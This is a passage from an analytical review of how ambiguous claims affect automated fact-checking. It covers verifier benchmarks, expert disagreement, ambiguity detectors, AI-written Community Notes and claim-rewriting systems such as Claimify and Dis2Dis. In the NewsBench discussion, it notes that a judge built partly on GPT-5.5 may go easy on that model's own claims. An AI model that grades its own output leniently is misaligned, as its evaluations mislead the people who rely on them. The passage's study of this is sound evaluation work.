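Only the linguistic type is mainly about wording. Most of the other cases depend on how much a verifier may infer or assume, which a dataset's instructions could specify. Such instructions have a large effect. One of Seo and colleagues' prompts told models to accept a statement if the document strongly implied it. The other told them to reject a statement if any of its information was missing from the document, and included nine worked examples. Their figures imply that OpenAI's o1, given the same documents, accepted 86% of the GrayFacts statements with the first prompt and 60% with the second, so many of its verdicts depended on the standard the prompt set.

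Cleaning the data also changed which verifiers looked best. The table gives macro F1 for four of the nine that Seo and colleagues ranked.

| Verifier | Before cleaning | ClearFacts | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 73.4 | 81.2 | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 9.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 67.2 | 13.5 |

MiniCheck was slightly ahead of o1 before the cleaning and more than four points behind afterwards. Seo and colleagues conclude that disputed and wrong labels can distort a ranking, which is surely right. But their selection method probably favoured the LLMs. They read an item only if one of the four LLMs had contradicted its label, so they corrected or removed many cases where LLMs had lost points unfairly. They had no similar way to find cases where MiniCheck was right and both the label and the LLMs were wrong. Leaving those four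 LLMs out of the ranking reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because models such as o1 are likely to make similar judgements.

The same selection helps explain the very low scores on GrayFacts, since even perfectly clear items would give low scores if chosen this way. Seo and colleagues suggest another cause, that datasets label ambiguous cases differently, and both explanations may be true.

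Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 agreed with each other on 85.3% of ClearFacts but on only 69.2% of GrayFacts. Because this comparison doesn't use the labels, it is better evidence that the GrayFacts items are hard to judge.

The 9.1% figure excludes the roughly 42% of statements that a language model had already filtered out as unclear or unverifiable, so it doesn't show how often a working verifier will encounter ambiguous statements. In samples of 100 statements, the filter rejected 6% from one dataset and 85% from another. It was deliberately strict, so it probably removed some statements that were clear and verifiable. Seo and colleagues warn readers not to apply their combined figure of 16% ambiguous or mislabelled items to the full datasets.

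### How strict should a fact-checker be?

Experts also disagree about verdicts. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) had specialists with fact-checking experience judge about 300 claims from AI-written answers about political news. Their agreement was only 0.39. If they marked about a fifth of the claims as false, the final proportion in the test, they would have given the same verdict roughly 80% of the time. Other experts in the project agreed more closely, at 0.72, on whether an answer was politically neutral.

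Wilde and colleagues looked for the cause of the disagreement in the experts' recorded reasoning. Most of the disagreement was about how strictly to apply the standard, not about the facts. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the structure of the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Experts who had read the same government statements could still disagree about whether enough states had said this to count as "most".

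NewsBench's rule is to mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicts it, and to count ambiguous claims as true. The rule protects writers from unfair accusations, but it could also let a misleading claim count as true because it has both a true and a false reading.

An automated judge built on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, was stricter than the experts. Senior fact-checkers reviewed over 200 claims that the judge had marked false and the experts had marked true. In 60% of these cases, they found that the judge's verdict was correct or that the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. One such claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some were still in force. After adding the false claims that the judge had correctly identified, Wilde and colleagues found that about 85% of its "false" verdicts were correct or defensible.

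That figure is hard to interpret because it combines two different outcomes. The Iran claim was wrong as written, so the judge caught a mistake that the experts missed. Under NewsBench's own rule, a claim that is merely ambiguous should count as true, so a "false" verdict on it is still an error, however defensible. Wilde and colleagues do not report how many cases were of each kind.

Small differences in the judge's strictness can have a large effect on the published results. A response fails NewsBench's factuality test if the judge marks even one of its claims false, and responses from Claude Opus 4.7 contained 17 claims on average. The judge marked only 4.3% of that model's claims false, but 41% of its responses failed. Only 9% of GPT-5.5's responses failed. GPT-5.5 may well be more accurate, but it was also one of the two models used in the judge, and a model may be less likely to mark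 a claim false if it would make the same claim itself.

Test designers could reduce these problems by publishing each expert's verdict and reasons with the final label. They could then report results on disputed claims separately, and count a verdict as an error only if no plausible reading of the claim and no reasonable standard of proof would support it.

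## Detecting claims that are open to more than one reading

A fact-checker must notice that a claim has several readings before allowing for them. Researchers have tried to automate this detection by comparing a claim with paraphrases of it, counting its vague words, or asking a language model to list its readings.

### Comparing a claim with its own paraphrases

A paraphrase of an ambiguous sentence often settles on one meaning. Someone who rewords "All the vaccines don't protect against the new variant" may well write "None of the vaccines protects against it". The original entails that paraphrase on one reading and leaves it open on the other, so the pair deserves two NLI labels. Liu and colleagues, who built the AmbiEnt dataset, turned this into a detector:

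1. A language model paraphrases the claim five times. They used InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, with the bare instruction "Paraphrase the text."
2. Software pairs the claim, as the premise, with each paraphrase, as the hypothesis.
3. A multilabel NLI model gives each pair every label that scores above a threshold.
4. If any pair receives two or more labels, the system flags the claim. The paraphrase in that pair should show where the ambiguity lies.

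One of their test claims was "When President Obama was elected, the market crashed", which PolitiFact had rated Barely True. One paraphrase began "The stock market reacted immediately to President Obama's election in 2008". If "when" only dates the crash, the claim doesn't settle whether the market was reacting to the election, so the label is neutral. If the speaker means that the election caused the crash, the claim entails the paraphrase. The NLI model returned both labels, and the word "reacted" shows the user how the two readings differ. The causal reading is an implicature, so the method can also catch some of the misleading suggestions that half-truth detectors look for.

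The method needs no evidence, so a platform could run it before a writer publishes a post. But it will also flag claims whose readings all lead to the same verdict.

### What the test on 200 claims implies

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on 200 claims that PolitiFact had checked. They counted a claim as ambiguous only if the fact-check described an ambiguity, regardless of their own judgment. The detector found 88.8% of the ambiguous claims (its recall), but only 12.4% of the claims it flagged were ambiguous (its precision).

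They published no counts. The table is a reconstruction that fits both percentages:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check describes an ambiguity | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| Fact-check describes none | 113 | 69 | 182 |
| Total | 129 | 71 | 200 |

On these counts, a program that flagged every claim would find all the ambiguous ones with a precision of 9%, so the detector's 12.4% is a small improvement. Picking 129 claims at random would find about 12 of the 18 ambiguous ones, while the detector found 16. Random picks would do that well only about one time in 50, so the detector is probably better than chance. But the published rates fit equally well if the detector flagged 193 claims and found 24 of 27 ambiguous ones, in which case it did slightly worse than flagging everything.

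The detector's design makes false alarms likely. Its threshold, which Liu and colleagues had tuned on AmbiEnt, was typically equivalent to a probability of only about 12%, and a clear claim is wrongly flagged if any of its five paraphrases receives two labels. If each paraphrase did so 18% of the time, independently of the others, the detector would flag more than 60% of clear claims.

Precision also depends on how common ambiguous claims are. The next table applies the reconstructed error rates to 1,000 claims. An ambiguous share of 2.7% is the rough estimate from Seo and colleagues' fact-verification data, and 35% is about the share in AmbiEnt.

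| Share of claims that are ambiguous | Ambiguous claims flagged | Clear claims flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | 24 | 604 | 4% |
| 9% | 80 | 565 | 12% |
| 35% | 311 | 404 | 44% |

Liu and colleagues reply that many of the false alarms were real ambiguities that the fact-checkers hadn't mentioned. In one convincing example, a claim that Donald Trump said "on his very first day in office" he would require schools to allow guns, the quoted phrase could refer to when he said it or when the requirement would take effect. A weaker example is the claim that Rhode Island is "almost dead last" in how long murderers must serve before parole, which InstructGPT paraphrased as putting the state among those with the longest terms. Most people would take "last" to mean the shortest, so InstructGPT's paraphrase may simply be wrong.

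Researchers could test the reply by mixing the 113 false alarms with the 69 claims that the detector correctly left unflagged, then asking people who don't know which are which whether each claim has a second plausible reading. These people could use the checklist from Seo and colleagues, checking whether a key term has several meanings or the sentence structure allows several interpretations, and explaining any debatable point. If they found a second reading in 40% of the false alarms and 10% of the other claims, the detector's true precision would be about 47%. If they found one equally often in both groups, the reply would fail, even if they found many ambiguities.

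### Counting vague words

A much simpler program can look words up in a list. Icard, Claveau and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring vagueness and subjectivity in texts*, describe VAGO, which searches French or English text for terms of four kinds:

| Kind of vagueness | Examples | Treated as | Terms in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation | approximately | Factual | 9 |
| Generality | some, at most | Factual | 18 |
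| Degree (one scale) | big, old | Subjective | 43 |
| Combinatorial (several scales at once) | good, intelligent | Subjective | 1,570 |

A sentence's vagueness score is its number of vague words divided by its total number of words. VAGO also counts named entities, such as people, places, dates and numbers, to measure detail:

detail relative to vagueness = named entities ÷ (named entities + vague words)

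"To quickly cure Covid-19, one must take an excellent herbal decoction" has two vague words out of 11, "quickly" and "excellent", so its vagueness score is 0.18. Its only named entity is Covid-19, which gives a detail score of 1/3.

Icard and colleagues tried VAGO on ten statements that the Pew Research Center had used to test whether people could tell facts from opinions. VAGO classified all five opinions correctly, but it also classified three of the five factual statements as opinions. One of these was the statement that health care costs per person in the US are the highest in the developed world, which it misclassified because of the word "highest". VAGO has rules to avoid treating "tall" as vague in "taller" or "5 feet tall", but it had none for superlatives.

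VAGO takes little compute and shows the user which word raised the score, but it can't detect ambiguity. For example, "John and Anna are married" has two meanings, though it contains no term of the four kinds. A high score also doesn't show that the verdict depends on the vague word.

Vague wording also does not reliably indicate falsehood. *A Multi-Label Dataset of French Fake News* (2024) reports that VAGO's vagueness and opinion scores were higher for texts that annotators found more subjective or exaggerated, but not for texts they called fake news or false information. In *Propaganda Forensics* (2026), AI-written articles from an influence campaign scored as vaguer and less detailed than a comparison set, but this finding covers only one campaign's style, and honest opinion pieces would probably score high for vagueness too.

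### Asking a language model for the readings

A language model can generate readings that no word list covers. When Liu and colleagues prompted GPT-4 for readings in 2023, they stated in the prompt that each item was ambiguous. Detection is harder because the system must first determine whether a claim is ambiguous.

Claimify, a system described in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), uses a model to detect ambiguous sentences in two steps. The model first checks whether a sentence has an unclear structure or an unclear reference, such as "they" or "next year" in "They will update the policy next year". It then judges whether a group of readers, given the context, would probably agree on the right interpretation. If they wouldn't, Claimify sets the sentence aside. This standard sensibly ignores readings that nobody would adopt, but it relies on the model's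 prediction of whether readers would agree.

The context used to interpret a claim should include the speaker. *We Demand Justice!* (2023) gives the example "protect our children from mass shootings", which could mean "ban guns" from one politician and "arm teachers" from another.

Newer models aren't always better at detecting ambiguity. Mo and colleagues tested models on ambiguous Chinese sentences and found that Qwen2.5-14B was the best at spotting the ambiguity, ahead of models from the later Qwen3 series. Without step-by-step reasoning, many models gave the same answer, such as "Yes", almost every time. There appear to be no published tests of the leading models of late 2026 on real political claims.

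Asking for every reading of a claim can also produce too many. According to *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, about 7% of the questions in AmbigQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions, have more than five interpretations, and one has 41. A fact-checking system could shorten the list by merging readings that lead to the same verdict.

### What to do with a flagged claim

A system that flags a claim as ambiguous can withhold its verdict, send the claim to a person, or show each reading with its own verdict.

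Withholding verdicts on ambiguous claims and sending those claims to people both require a precise detector. If the paraphrase method flags 129 of 200 claims, withholding verdicts leaves almost two-thirds unjudged, and sending the flagged claims to people saves only about a third of the work. People may not agree on the reading either. *Decide less, communicate more* (2025) describes medical experts who kept interpreting patients' claims differently, such as the claim that pineapple juice is "good for sinus issues", even after receiving notes meant to narrow down the meaning. Experts can handle such claims much better if they can ask the patient what they meant than if they have to choose a label.

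False alarms do less harm when a system shows users the possible readings, because users can ignore an implausible one. But an invented second reading can still make a plain falsehood look arguable and give the speaker an excuse.

Seeing two sides of an argument may help people judge claims. Rahman et al. (2025) found in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* that people judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change 4–10% more accurately after a debate between AI systems than after advice from one. The debates were about whether claims were true, not what they meant, so the result may not apply to competing readings of a claim.

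### Explanations for wrong verdicts

Explaining a single verdict is riskier. Han, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Detection* with ED2D, a system in which one team of GPT-4o agents argues that a claim is true and another argues that it is false, using evidence from sources such as Wikipedia. A panel of AI judges then picks a winner. The two sides' scores on each criterion always add up to seven, which rules out a tie, so ED2D has to label a claim true or false even if it is true on one reading and false on another.

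They recruited 200 people and split them into two groups, one for claims that ED2D had judged correctly and one for claims it had misjudged. In each group, 25 people saw no explanation, 25 saw ED2D's, 25 saw a fact-check by Snopes, and 25 saw both. The table shows how often people correctly judged the false claims.

| Explanation shown | ED2D was right | ED2D was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 59.6% |
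| ED2D | 80.4% | 42.0% |
| Snopes | 85.6% | 81.2% |
| Both | 88.0% | 68.0% |

When ED2D called a false claim true, its explanation left people worse off than no explanation. It also undid more than half of the benefit of the Snopes article. This happened even though participants had been warned that some explanations might be AI-generated and unreliable, and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

An ED2D explanation raised readers' accuracy on false claims by about 17 points when it was right and lowered it by about 18 when it was wrong, so these explanations help on balance if the system is right more than about half the time. ED2D was right on 81% of the false Snopes claims. Han and colleagues did not test ambiguous claims separately, but if a claim has two readings and the verifier picks one, its verdict may be right for the reader's interpretation only about half the time, and then a persuasive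 explanation has no net benefit.

### Community Notes on X

On the social network X, contributors to the Community Notes programme propose short explanatory notes with sources, and other contributors rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if contributors who have usually disagreed in the past rate it helpful.

X's documentation for AI note writers lists two classifications for a post, "misinformed or potentially misleading" and "not misleading". A writer who chooses the first must give at least one reason, such as a factual error, outdated information, missing important context, or a disputed claim presented as fact. None of the available reasons covers unclear wording, so they can't show how many notes concern ambiguous posts.

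The rating rule may also make such notes less likely to appear. People who take the vaccine post to mean "not all" may find a correction unnecessary, while those who take it to mean "none" find it helpful. If the two interpretations follow political lines, X will probably never show the note.

AI systems have written Community Notes since September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the programme, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that one system, the Community Writer, produced 52% of the notes shown in June 2026. It predicts which posts are likely to receive a helpful note, drafts several with versions of the Grok model, discards weak drafts, and deletes notes that get poor early ratings.

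Studies disagree about whether X shows AI notes more often than human ones:

| Study | AI notes shown | Human notes shown | What it compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* | 18.0% | 8.9% | All notes over seven months |
| Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* | 13.1% | 18.0% | One AI writer and humans on the same posts |

Factors other than note quality affect both comparisons. AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already questioned, which probably helps them in the first study. In the second, human notes usually came earlier and collected more ratings. When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher for helpfulness than the human notes (0.21 versus 0.18).

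Every AI note in R Street's data classified the post as misleading, compared with 82.4% of human notes. R Street attributes this to X's interface for AI writers, although X's documentation lists both "misleading" and "not misleading" as options. The AI writers cited missing context in 80.3% of their notes, compared with 59.5% for humans. Raters most often complained that AI notes were unnecessary, as one would expect if the AI writers treated too many omissions as misleading.

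A wrong note can do harm before anyone approves it. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes an AI-written draft note that wrongly dated a new video of a Boston protest to 2017. Only some users could see the draft, and X never published it, but screenshots spread and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on them.

Missing notes are a much more common problem. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found no note on 93.1% of the false posts about the midterm elections that it examined.

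X's rules also give AI writers a reason to avoid ambiguous posts. Each writer's daily limit depends on its hit rate, which is the number of its notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by the number of its notes that count. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. A developer who wants the higher limit will do best with posts that raters readily agree on, such as old footage presented as new, and will tend to skip posts that readers understand in two ways.

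## Rewriting a claim so that it has one reading

A system that finds an unclear claim can rewrite it instead of only flagging it. Before searching for evidence, the system has only the claim and the surrounding text, so it tries to recover what the speaker meant. After the search, it can rewrite the claim to state what the evidence supports, whether or not the speaker meant that.

Staliūnaitė and Vlachos (2025), in *DIS2DIS*, give the example "You can drink at any age in Wisconsin". The state's drinking age is 21, but younger people can drink if they are with a parent, legal guardian or spouse who is old enough. If the speaker had just been talking about family meals, a system could add "with your parents" to the claim before looking up the law. Without that context, it would have to look up the law to find out that it matters who the drinker is with.

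### Making a sentence understandable on its own

Decontextualisation means rewriting a sentence so that people can understand it without the surrounding text. Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, also require the new sentence to be true in exactly the cases where the original was true in its context. For example, "their best result" in an article about Croatian football becomes "the Croatia national football team's best result in the FIFA World Cup".

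In Choi and colleagues' training data, annotators left 31% of Wikipedia sentences as they were, fixed 60% with small edits and judged 9% impossible to rewrite. These rates would probably differ for misleading posts. Choi and colleagues chose Wikipedia because its authors write for a general audience, and they considered social media posts hard to rewrite because their meaning depends so much on who is talking to whom.

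Their definition also deliberately leaves out implicature. A rewrite of the news story about the doctor who died after his vaccination would count as correct even if it no longer suggested that the vaccine killed him.

That loss happens in practice. Wilder, Kadapala and colleagues (2025), in *UNH at CheckThat! 2025*, tried several ways of extracting the main claim from social media posts. One post gave a US senator's salary as $174,000 a year and added, "This is Joe Biden's house... seems legit". The table shows the claims that three methods extracted from this post and each method's average score for word overlap with human-written claims.

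| Method | Average overlap | Extracted claim |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 Large, fully fine-tuned | 0.56 | Joe Biden owns the house in this photo. |
| Flan-T5 Base, lightly fine-tuned | 0.31 | Joe Biden's house is a fake |
| Llama 3.3 70B with examples and one round of refinement | 0.24 | The house looks too expensive for a senator's salary, which suggests hidden wealth (shortened) |

Only the lowest-scoring method kept the accusation. A fact-checker given the top-scoring claim would look up who owns the house and might well rate the claim Supported. Refining the claim repeatedly didn't help either, because the model began adding facts that weren't in the post.

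Adding too much context causes a different problem. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, discuss a claim that Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the claim gives only her name, a verifier may accept evidence about another Ann Jansson. If the rewrite adds her date of birth and her club, the verifier may reject good evidence that doesn't mention them. Gunjal and Durrett recommend the version that the most documents would support while still identifying her, such as "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer".

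To measure how often excess detail causes wrong verdicts, Gunjal and Durrett generated evidence that supported the original claim but omitted something the rewrite had added. With a loosely worded rewriting prompt, 13.4% of all claims changed from supported to unsupported, compared with 3.9% for a stricter one. After reading these cases, they blamed unnecessary detail for 72.5% of the changes under the loose prompt (about 10% of all claims) and 43.8% under the stricter one (about 2%). Real evidence would probably cause fewer such errors, since they designed theirs to expose the problem.

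### How Claimify resolves ambiguity

Claimify, Microsoft's system for extracting claims from AI-written answers, decontextualises sentences but refuses to guess when they are ambiguous. It works in four stages:

1. It splits an answer into sentences and collects context for each one, including the five sentences before it.
2. A language model discards sentences with nothing to verify and trims opinions from the rest.
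3. The model looks for ambiguity and tries to resolve it from the context and the user's question.
4. The model divides each clear sentence into short claims that make sense alone.

The third stage covers referential ambiguity, where a word such as "they" could refer to several things, and structural ambiguity, where the grammar allows several readings. The model counts an ambiguity as resolvable if a group of readers would probably agree on the right reading. It judges each sentence three times, and the sentence moves on only if the model finds it clear or resolvable at least twice.

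*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* illustrates structural ambiguity with "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B". Suppose the evidence shows that Company A used AI only for energy and Company B only for agriculture:

| Reading | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Both companies made advances in both fields | Refuted |
| Company A made advances in energy, and Company B in agriculture | Supported |

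If the context explains that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces farms' water use, most readers would take the sentence to mean that each company works in a different field, so Claimify rewrites it that way. If the context only calls both companies "environmental pioneers", Claimify labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing from it.

The two readings can both be true, although Microsoft's blog post *Claimify* calls them mutually exclusive. Evidence that both companies made advances in both fields would also show that Company A made advances in energy and Company B in agriculture. It would therefore support the sentence on either reading, and nobody would need to choose between them. The Claimify system can't take advantage of this because it runs before the search for evidence.

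### Claimify's results and the sentences it drops

The researchers tested Claimify on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot and compared it with up to five other methods, all running on GPT-4o.

| Test | Claimify | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted claims that follow from the source text | 99.0% | 89.1–99.2% |
| Sentences correctly sorted by whether they contain a factual claim | 91.8% | 63.7–81.6% |
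| Details correctly included or left out | 87.9% | 64.7–76.9% |
| Claims that kept the context needed for a sound verdict | 80.6% | 78.2–78.4% |

For the last test, a model added all the available context to each claim, and a verifier checked the short and full versions separately. A claim failed if the two verdicts differed, or if both versions were supported but the evidence for the short one didn't support the full one. Microsoft gives the example "The World Trade Organization has supported trade barriers". A verifier would probably reject this, but the source sentence was about barriers against countries that had broken their obligations, and the organisation has supported those barriers. Claimify leads by only about two points on this test, so it still loses important context nearly as often as its rivals.

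The 91.8% score for sorting sentences leaves out those that Claimify dropped as ambiguous. This makes little difference, because the published figures imply that it dropped only about 70 valid sentences out of 6,490. Counting all of them as errors would lower the score by about one point.

Such a low number could mean that Copilot's answers are mostly clear or that Claimify misses many second readings. The researchers didn't measure how accurately Claimify detects ambiguity. In Shore and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o found at most 21% of the ambiguous AmbiEnt items, so Claimify may well be missing some too.

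When Claimify drops an ambiguous sentence, it also drops the parts that were clear. In an example from Microsoft, a sentence about floods in Derna, Libya, reported a UN finding that contaminated water had made many residents ill, "highlighting the need for improved water management". Claimify couldn't determine whether the UN or the writer had drawn that conclusion, so it discarded the health finding too. With public claims, a rule like this would let a speaker keep a false statement from being checked by attaching an ambiguous remark to it.

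The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) also requires the model to stop if the context leaves several reasonable meanings. *TriQua* (2026) is more permissive. Under its instructions for judging extracted facts, an unclear reference passes if the source text was equally vague and fails only if the source would have made it clear. The claim can then still be checked, but the verifier has to deal with the ambiguity.

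### Dis2Dis and repeated revision

Staliūnaitė and Vlachos built Dis2Dis (short for Disagreement to Disambiguation) mostly from AmbiFC claims that had divided annotators. Unlike Claimify, their method starts from the evidence:

1. An annotator labels the claim supported, refuted, ambiguous or unsubstantiated, which means that the evidence doesn't answer the question the claim raises.
2. The same annotator revises the claim so that the evidence clearly supports it.
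3. Another annotator receives the revision as if it were a new claim and repeats both steps.
4. The process ends when an annotator labels the claim supported. If nobody has done so after three revisions, the final version states that the evidence leaves the matter unclear.

The claim that the king of Cambodia has power became "The king of Cambodia has no political power, but has had influence". The dataset contains 1,501 items, of which 762 are ambiguous. The ambiguous items took one to three edits to reduce to a single reading, and one edit was enough for about half of them.

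A test for prospective annotators showed the need for further edits. The claim was "Gold is the highest an album can go", and the evidence listed the Platinum, Multi-Platinum and Diamond awards in that order. When revising the claim, 15% of the annotators named Platinum as the highest award and 6% named Multi-Platinum. These annotators had apparently stopped reading once they found an award above Gold. A second person checking the Platinum version would find Multi-Platinum in the next sentence, and a third could find Diamond.

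The Gold claim is false, so the example shows careless reading more than ambiguity. But an annotator checking an ambiguous claim could just as easily miss a condition near the end of a passage. Repeated revision reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because one careless acceptance ends the process.

### Why textual similarity is a weak measure

Staliūnaitė and Vlachos trained a small language model, Flan-T5 with 250 million parameters, to write such revisions. Their best version writes many candidates and picks the one most similar to the rest. They report a similarity score of 92.22 for it on ambiguous items only, and successful disambiguation 72% of the time across all items, including those that needed no change.

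| Method | Similarity, ambiguous items | Judged successful, ambiguous items | Judged successful, all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the claim unchanged | 93.85 | 10% | 27% |
| Llama 3 8B with eight examples | 93.12 | 60% | 67% |
| Best trained model | 92.22 | 74% | 72% |
| Human revision | 97.57 | 85% | 82% |

The similarity scores rank the three automatic methods in the reverse order of their success rates on ambiguous items. Copying the claim gets the highest similarity score, even though it clarifies nothing.

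BertScore measures similarity by comparing numerical representations of the meanings of the words in a system's revision and a human-written one. Ambiguous claims average 12.5 words and their human revisions 18.2, so most of the words in the two revisions are the same whether or not the system adds the right detail. To see the problem with a simple count of shared words, suppose the human version is "You can get held back in 7th grade in certain countries".

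| System's version | Acceptable? | Word overlap (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| You can get held back in 7th grade | No | 0.84 |
| You can get held back in 7th grade in every country | No | 0.82 |
| Some countries hold pupils back in 7th grade | Yes | 0.53 |

All eight words of the unchanged claim appear in the 11-word human version, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.73 (8/11), and its combined score is 0.84. BertScore would give the good paraphrase more credit because it recognises related words, but it also rewards copying.

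Human raters judged whether each revision kept the claim's subject and was fully supported by the evidence. The resulting success rates are more meaningful than the similarity scores but less precise, because the raters saw only 50 test items and their agreement was 0.56. The trained model's lead over Llama was not statistically significant. Both models are small and old, so a current one might do much better.

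### Objections to rewriting

A Dis2Dis revision is supposed to be true even if the original claim was false. The Gold claim, for example, becomes "Diamond is the highest an album can go". A platform that showed only the revision and a Supported label would hide the error it was meant to report. *SUCEA* (2025) describes a system that edits claims to help its search, and its instructions include correcting inaccuracies. The edited claim may be a better search query, but the verifier still has to judge the original.

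The chosen reading may also differ from the one the audience took. For the post "All the vaccines don't protect against the new variant", a system that looks for a supported reading would write "Not all the vaccines protect". The 40% of readers who thought that none of the vaccines protect against the variant would not see their belief refuted.

A model that rewrites a claim after seeing the evidence tends to find a reading that fits the evidence. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, studied an extreme case by giving models the recorded answers to underspecified questions before asking them to rewrite the questions. On one dataset, this raised GPT-4o's F1 from 37.0 to 57.3. Huang and colleagues treat the gain as an upper bound, because a system in actual use would not have the answers.

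The Dis2Dis guidelines also favour the reading that the evidence covers. "You can keep a gray wolf as a pet" could mean that this is possible, legal or practical. The evidence covers only the practical difficulties, so raters had to accept a revision about how hard wolves are to manage and reject one saying that the legal position was unclear. Someone who wanted to know whether owning a wolf was legal would learn only that wolves are hard to manage.

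Staliūnaitė and Vlachos reply that a revision is meant to explain why people dispute the claim, not to represent the speaker's intention. It shows how someone would have to read the claim for the evidence to support it. The revision must also stay on the same subject. One claim was that nobody died when the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed, and the evidence mentioned 145 deaths in a later blizzard. A revision about the blizzard deaths would be true, but their raters would count it as a failure.

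This reply is convincing if users see the original claim beside the revision and understand what the revision is for, but it doesn't justify giving the original a Supported verdict. Staliūnaitė and Vlachos warn that people could misuse their dataset to obscure claims.

Greater agreement among annotators also does not prove that a rewrite keeps the original meaning. *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (2025) reports that rewriting unclear sentences in story summaries raised annotator agreement by 21 percentage points. That suggests the new sentences were clearer, but agreement would also rise if a rewriter replaced every disputed claim with an obvious truth.

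### Two rewrites with opposite verdicts

A system can avoid most of these objections by also writing out the reading that the evidence refutes. For the Wisconsin claim, the evidence contains the condition that separates the readings. The system adds that condition to one rewrite and its opposite to the other, then checks both rewrites. The brackets, a notation borrowed from Claimify, mark words that the speaker didn't use.

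| Rewrite | Verdict |
|---|---|
| You can drink at any age in Wisconsin [if you are with a parent, guardian or spouse of legal drinking age]. | Supported |
| You can drink at any age in Wisconsin [without a parent, guardian or spouse of legal drinking age]. | Refuted |

Each reading gets its own verdict, and neither verdict depends on what the speaker meant. A 16-year-old who took the claim to mean that anyone can order a beer alone would see that this is wrong, and the speaker would get credit for the reading that is right.

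Writing both versions also helps catch mistakes. In the Dis2Dis materials, the only rewrite of this claim allows drinking at any age "with someone who is of legal drinking age". That is false, because a 22-year-old friend is old enough but is not a parent, guardian or spouse. A system that also had to write the opposite condition and check it against the law would have a second chance to catch the error.

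Other claims are harder to divide. According to the evidence for "You can get held back in 7th grade", Germany, France and several other countries make pupils repeat a year, while Norway, Denmark and Sweden don't allow it at that age. The human revision, "in certain countries", is true but doesn't tell a parent in Oslo whether a child there can be held back. Two rewrites, each naming the countries in one group, would answer that, and the verdict for any country the evidence didn't mention would remain Not Enough Evidence.
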